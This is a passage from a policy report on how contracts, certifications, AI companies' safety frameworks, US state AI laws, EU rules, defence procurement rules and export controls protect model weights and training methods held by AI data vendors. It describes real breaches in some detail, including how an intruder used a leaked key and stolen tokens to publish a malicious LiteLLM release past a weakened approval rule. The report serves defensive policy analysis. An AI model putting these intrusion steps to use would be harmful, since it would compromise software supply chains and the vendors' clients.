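A breach-notice clause sets how quickly a vendor must report an intrusion. Seventy-two hours is a common limit, and the Uber case suggests that it can be far too long. If Uber's provider was Fireworks, it found the misuse on 6 October and told Uber on the 9th, roughly meeting a 72-hour deadline. But the intruder opened Uber's storage on the 7th, before that notice. A vendor that holds clients' keys should therefore warn them within hours of suspecting a problem. Vendors have a reason to resist this, because a client that hears of a possible breach may stop work, as Meta did with Mercor.

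An audit right lets the client inspect the vendor's security. It would have worked best on the documents that Scale and Surge left open, since an inspector could have found the problem by trying the links from an outside account. An audit probably would not reveal rented accounts, which look like any others. Inspections are also awkward when rivals share a vendor. Larch, the invented AI company, cannot search the servers of its vendor, Quill, without seeing other labs' files, so Quill will probably offer an outside auditor's report instead.

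Larch also has rights only against Quill, unless the contract makes Quill impose the same terms on its own suppliers. Even a contract like that would not cover most free software, whose developers usually disclaim all liability in the licence. If Mercor used the free version of LiteLLM, it probably could not hold anyone responsible for the poisoned release.

A deletion clause helps most if the data is deleted long before a breach. If Quill deleted its archive of the lease project once Larch had paid the invoice, a thief who arrived a year later would not find it. After a breach, deletion is hard to verify, as Notion found when Fireworks still had data that Notion had deleted. Requiring Fireworks to delete data would not have protected most of Cursor's old coding records, because they were in Cursor's own storage and Fireworks had only the key.

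Suppliers usually cap what they owe a client, often at the previous year's fees. In the earlier illustration, a vendor would have bought a $2 million security control if it had owed its ten clients another $13.3 million after a breach. If each client pays $1 million a year and the vendor's liability to each is capped at that amount, the ten can recover only $10 million in total, so the vendor still does not buy the control. Doubling the cap would change its decision, provided the clients could prove where the leak came from and the vendor could pay.

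Confidentiality agreements with individual workers are even weaker. If Dana, the lawyer in the lease example, sold Larch's instructions, Dana probably could not pay for the damage. A judgment against a freelancer in another country is also hard to enforce. Someone who rents a worker's account has not signed anything with the vendor.

### What a security certificate is worth

Many clients rely on certificates because they cannot inspect every supplier. For a SOC 2 Type 2 report, an outside auditor tests whether a company's security controls worked over a period of months. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. Apostol reports in *Delve Provided Certifications for LiteLLM Before Malware Breach* that LiteLLM had both credentials when attackers put malware in its software package in March 2026.

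LiteLLM had obtained them through Delve, a startup that automates compliance work. In *Delve*, an anonymous critic called deepdelver accused the startup of faking evidence and relying on auditors who simply approved its reports. Digital Today reported that Delve's founder denied the allegations and offered customers free retesting and new audits.

Even if the allegations are true, they probably do not explain the March breach. One of LiteLLM's mistakes was not locking its build tools to specific versions, and TierZero, a technology vendor, points out that a SOC 2 audit does not test for this.

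LiteLLM dropped Delve within a week of the attack. On 30 March its chief executive announced a new certification with one of Delve's competitors and promised to find independent auditors (Dholakia, *LiteLLM + Vanta*). The new SOC 2 report was ready on 8 September, according to LiteLLM's *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available*. Six weeks later, attackers published another malicious version of LiteLLM.

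The second attack began with a master key to LiteLLM's internal system for running AI agents, which someone at the company accidentally published on 27 May, according to *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026). The company quickly noticed, removed the file containing it and listed the key for cancellation, but nobody cancelled it. An intruder used the key 136 days later, on 10 October, and found a token inside the system with control over all of LiteLLM's code repositories. The intruder then used that token to steal more tokens.

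LiteLLM normally required an engineer to start each release and a special account to approve it. That account was locked to a device in LiteLLM's office. Earlier in the week of 21 October, LiteLLM had relaxed this rule so that any two engineers could publish urgent fixes. On 21 October the intruder started a release with one stolen token and approved it with another. Wang concedes that the intruder could have removed the original rule anyway. The copy on PyPI was available for about 1 hour 43 minutes, so a one-day waiting period would again have protected users.

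The exposed key had been usable for 104 days when the new SOC 2 report came out. An auditor who checks a sample of controls could easily miss one key, and a rule requiring two people to approve each release would look sound to that auditor. LiteLLM says it also hired outside specialists to review its program after March, but such reviewers look for flaws in the code, and the October intruder used a genuine key.

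Changing to a more reputable certification firm did not protect LiteLLM. A client would have learned more by asking which exposed keys LiteLLM had not yet cancelled than from the certificate. Still, two breaches at one company do not show that certificates are useless, and measuring their value would require comparing breach rates at similar companies with and without them.

### What the AI companies promise

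AI developers describe their own security in safety frameworks, which are public documents on how they will manage the risks of more capable models. Bengio and colleagues report that twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, and that most such efforts remain voluntary.

Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, activated in May 2025, aims to stop criminal groups, corporate spies and most insiders from stealing model weights. It does not cover states that target Anthropic specifically, or insiders who have or can request access to systems that process weights. Anthropic also promised to document how its models would meet the standard when deployed in a partner's environment. Of these commitments, this is the most relevant to the Mythos case, although the group in that case reportedly used the model without taking its weights. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy that set the standard,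 separating what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do.

Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework recommends security levels based on RAND's, from SL2 for some dangerous abilities to SL4 for models that could automate AI research. SL4 is meant to defend against state intelligence services, so as written it goes further than ASL-3. But SL4 is a recommendation for future models, whereas Anthropic said it had put ASL-3 into effect. OpenAI's April 2025 framework requires stronger controls for models with "High" capability, including controls on access and suppliers, but does not specify what level of attacker they must stop.

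All three frameworks mainly covered models and their weights. None of these versions set a security level for grading rules held by a data vendor, so a company could keep every commitment in its framework and still have its methods stolen through a firm like Mercor.

### Trade secrets in a vendor's hands

American trade secret law can protect model weights, grading rules, unpublished training data and training methods. The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 covers business and technical information if the owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret and if it is valuable because competitors do not know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. Congress expanded the act in 2016 to let victims sue in federal court.

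A company does not lose trade secret protection just by giving a secret to a vendor. In *Rockwell Graphic Systems v. DEV Industries* (1991), Rockwell, which made printing presses, had sent drawings of parts to outside machine shops under confidentiality agreements but had not always got them back. The trial judge ruled that Rockwell had guarded the drawings too loosely and dismissed the case. An appeals court revived it, reasoning that stricter precautions would have cost Rockwell money and slowed its work. Whether an owner has done enough depends on how the benefits of further precautions compare with the expense and disruption, and a jury should usually decide.

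An AI company that limits who sees its instructions and requires vendors to keep them confidential has a good case even if someone hacks the vendor. A case over the open links at Surge would be harder to win. Anthropic said it did not know that the spreadsheet of websites existed, so a court might have to decide whether Anthropic had supervised Surge adequately. The court would also have to decide who owned a document that Surge had written, though a contract can settle ownership in advance.

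Trade secret law permits independent discovery and reverse engineering, and it does not stop a vendor's engineers from using their general skill for another client. It also works only against someone who can be identified and sued or prosecuted, so it threatens a rival with offices in California more than an anonymous extortion group. Economic espionage carries a maximum sentence of 15 years, compared with 10 for ordinary trade secret theft, but the required link to a foreign government can be hard to prove. A jury convicted Linwei Ding of economic espionage, but the judge later threw out those convictions for lack of evidence.

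The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, should cover an outsider who uses a contractor's stolen login. But in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people do not exceed their authorised access merely by misusing files they are allowed to open. If a contractor sold a company's instructions that they were allowed to open, trade secret law would apply, but the hacking law probably would not.

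### Three state laws about frontier models

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. All three cover companies that train "frontier models", which are models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the heaviest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. A data vendor that has never trained such a model has no duties under these laws, even if it holds secrets from many labs.

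California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the act, the framework must explain how the company protects "unreleased model weights" from transfer by internal or external parties. A promise about weights at a hosting firm could therefore become enforceable. However, lawmakers cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. The new maximum is at most 0.2% of a large developer's revenue. The same round of changes removed contractors from the bill's whistleblower protections.

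The laws also require developers to report a "critical safety incident", but the definition excludes most thefts. Under the part that covers model weights, accessing or copying them without authorisation counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury". The wording is the same in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and in an engrossed version, predating the governor's signature, of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

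Another part covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which includes more than $1 billion in damage. The damage must arise because a frontier model helped to make certain weapons, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. A developer might well lose more than $1 billion if its weights were stolen, but lost sales do not count.

New York first passed a broader definition. An earlier text from the New York State Senate included theft of weights, unauthorised access to them and unauthorised use of a frontier model, provided that the incident gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, whether or not anyone was injured. The Mythos access might have met this test, since Anthropic had restricted the model because of its potential for cyberattacks.

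Governor Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026). The compromise mostly followed California's law, and Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The state's financial services department can add reporting requirements by rule, so New York might be able to widen the reporting duty without another legislative vote.

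Where a reporting duty applies, California allows 15 days, and New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). All three require a warning within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

Illinois comes closest to checking on contractors. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year. The engrossed version requires the auditor to assess the developer's internal controls, including whether senior staff have the power to make employees and contractors carry out the framework. An auditor might therefore ask how a hosting firm protects model weights, but the framework does not have to cover labelling instructions.

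The auditor may see unredacted documents, so it is also one more contractor with access to secrets. The Illinois General Assembly anticipated this problem, so developers can require auditors to work on the premises and forbid them to copy or remove material.

### Europe's code of practice

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect those models and their physical infrastructure and to report serious incidents. Companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, but Meta declined. The Commission has been able to enforce these parts of the act since August 2026.

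Under the code's safety and security chapter, signatories must say which attackers their security should stop, including insiders and outside groups. They must keep a register of every device and location that stores unreleased weights, and check the backgrounds of contractors who could reach those weights. These measures would apply to a copy of Larch's weights held by an inference provider, but most would not apply to grading rules that Larch gave to Quill.

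Signatories to the code have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model, including theft of its weights. Unlike the American state laws, the code does not require an injury before this duty applies. But the AI Act's definition of a serious incident centres on harm, so a developer might still argue that it need not report a theft with no known victims.

### Does anyone have to report a stolen recipe?

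No American law seems to require a report simply because someone has stolen a training recipe. The state AI laws do not mention recipes, and trade secret law lets the owner sue but does not require the owner to tell anyone. State data breach laws protect personal information, so they would require Mercor to notify people whose Social Security numbers it had lost, but not to tell the public about a customer's grading rules.

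Listed companies are a partial exception. A 2023 Securities and Exchange Commission rule requires them to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. The rule covers any kind of stolen information, including information on a supplier's systems. But a $100 million loss could be material to Innodata but not to Google's parent, Alphabet, so the companies with the most valuable recipes may be the least likely to have to report a theft.

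European law comes close to a general duty to report theft. A 2024 regulation for cloud, data-centre and managed service providers counts the theft of trade secrets as a significant incident, and the provider must make an initial report within 24 hours. However, the regulation refers to the provider's own secrets. A cloud host that lost Larch's methods might not have to report the theft under that provision, and a data vendor like Quill probably falls outside the regulation.

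Larch's most reliable way to learn of a theft is therefore its contract with Quill. That contract would not require Quill to tell its other clients, or a government trying to count such thefts.

### American defence rules

The US Defense Department sets stricter requirements for its suppliers because it is their customer. Contractors that hold sensitive military information must meet the 110 security requirements, report cyber incidents within 72 hours, and pass the same duties on to subcontractors who handle that information. The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) scheme adds compliance checks, although the department suspended its wider use of outside assessments in July 2026.

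These rules protect the government's information, so they do not cover an ordinary labelling project for a chatbot. A vendor could follow every rule on a military project and still leave a commercial client's instructions in an open folder.

Congress has started to extend the scheme to AI. Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for 2026 directs the department to write a security framework for the AI it buys. It covers source code, model weights, training data and algorithms, according to OSIbeyond's *CMMC Is Getting an AI Upgrade*, an article on a compliance vendor's website. Section 1513 is the only American security rule described here that mentions training data.

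The department must then put the framework into its purchasing rules and CMMC, so that it binds contractors that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the military, as Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI* (2026) explains. It must also weigh the costs of the requirements against their benefits, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025).

It is unclear how far down the supply chain the framework will reach. Suppose OpenAI sells the Pentagon a model that it trained partly on data from Mercor. The framework could cover Mercor as a developer of that model, or only OpenAI. The first reading would bring many large data vendors under defence rules without a separate law, because they supply the same labs that sell to the military.

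A separate provision, section 1512, required the department to review its own AI security and report to Congress by 31 August 2026. The review was to identify gaps and recommend any new powers or resources the department needed, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*.

### Export controls

Export controls require a licence to send certain technology abroad. They give a company a reason to track where its files go, and they let prosecutors add a charge against a thief who sends controlled files overseas. But they are a poor substitute for security at a vendor.

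In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that would have controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models, using the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations that the state laws later adopted. The rule exempted weights that anyone could download and did not place similar controls on training data or labelling instructions. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

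Other export rules can still apply to a particular buyer. American companies generally need a licence to send American software or technology to firms on the Commerce Department's Entity List. The department added Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, in January 2025. A practice environment is software, so a sale to Zhipu might already need a licence. Ordinary text written by experts is harder to classify. Dagher thinks the government could stop such sales under existing law, but whether it can may depend on the product.

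A Justice Department rule that took effect in April 2025 limits the transfer of Americans' sensitive personal data to China and some other countries, including through contracts with vendors and employees. It covers facial biometrics when the data includes more than 1,000 people. The rule might cover Mercor's interview videos, but it would not cover its customers' grading rules.

### Which assets each instrument covers

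| Instrument | Whom it binds | Weights | Recipes and instructions | Training data | Logins and model access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor contract | Those who sign it | Yes, if listed | Yes, if listed | Yes, if listed | Yes, if listed |
| AI companies' frameworks | The company itself | Main focus | No set level | No set level | Mainly access to weights |
| Trade secret law | Anyone who steals or knowingly uses the secret | Yes | Yes, if the owner took reasonable measures | Yes, if unpublished | Poor fit; hacking law applies |
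| SB 53, RAISE Act, SB 315 | Frontier developers | Framework covers unreleased weights; theft reportable only after certain harms | No | No | No separate duty |
| EU code of practice | Developers that sign it | Yes, with a five-day reporting limit | Little | Little | Mainly access to weights |
| CMMC | Defence contractors | Only if military information | Only if military information | Only if military information | Systems holding such information |
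| Section 1513 | Contractors supplying AI to the Pentagon | Yes | Probably, through code and algorithms | Yes | Depends on the final framework |
| Withdrawn export rule of 2025 | Exporters | Yes, for advanced closed models | No | No | No |

### Should data vendors face defence-style rules?

The economic case for mandatory rules is that vendors bear only part of the damage when a client's secrets leak. A common outside assessment would also solve the problem of shared servers, because the assessor could examine all of Quill's systems without showing Larch its rivals' files. If vendors had to pass the rules on to their subcontractors, the client would gain some protection even at firms it has never heard of.

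Large AI companies could together demand the same terms from their suppliers, but competitors that jointly refuse to deal with a supplier risk breaking antitrust law. A government standard would remove that risk.

The largest vendors could afford an assessment. The official estimate for certifying a small business is $593,800, about 0.03% of Mercor's annualised revenue in June, although a company of Mercor's size would probably pay more. Since four firms hold most of the American market, a few assessments would cover much of the industry. But for a new vendor with $2 million in annual revenue, the same cost would be 30% of revenue. Small vendors might leave the market, and labs would then share even fewer suppliers. Congress has had similar concerns about defence firms. In 2025 a Senate committee wanted a report on how small businesses were coping with CMMC, according to *Senate policy bill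 orders cyber framework for AI procurement* (Friedman, 2025).

The existing requirements also only partly fit data vendors. They include controlling what appears on publicly accessible systems, which would have addressed the open documents at Scale and Surge. But the version that CMMC uses has no separate section on supply-chain risk, so a vendor could have met all 110 requirements and still installed the poisoned version of LiteLLM. The rules also work best on computers that the contractor manages. A vendor with 40,000 freelancers would have to supply remote desktops or keep sensitive projects off home computers.

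Compliance is another weakness. Freshfields' *AI supply chain and security* reports that some defence contractors accepted earlier security clauses without doing the work needed to understand and meet them. Outside audits have also contradicted some contractors' own scores. Applying the same rules to AI vendors without checking compliance would mostly produce paperwork. The Pentagon can refuse to buy from a contractor that fails the checks, but it has no such power over a vendor that works only for private labs. Congress would need to pass a law covering those vendors or make the labs responsible for them.

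A narrower rule would be easier to justify. It could apply only to vendors that have access to unreleased models or the confidential methods of several large developers. It could begin by requiring them to report a breach to every affected client and a government office within 72 hours, even if nobody has been hurt, and sooner when credentials are at risk. This would cost far less than certification and would start producing breach figures, which nobody has now. Outside tests could follow for the largest vendors. The reports would have to stay confidential, as incident reports under SB 53 do, because a public list of breached vendors would also help thieves choose targets.
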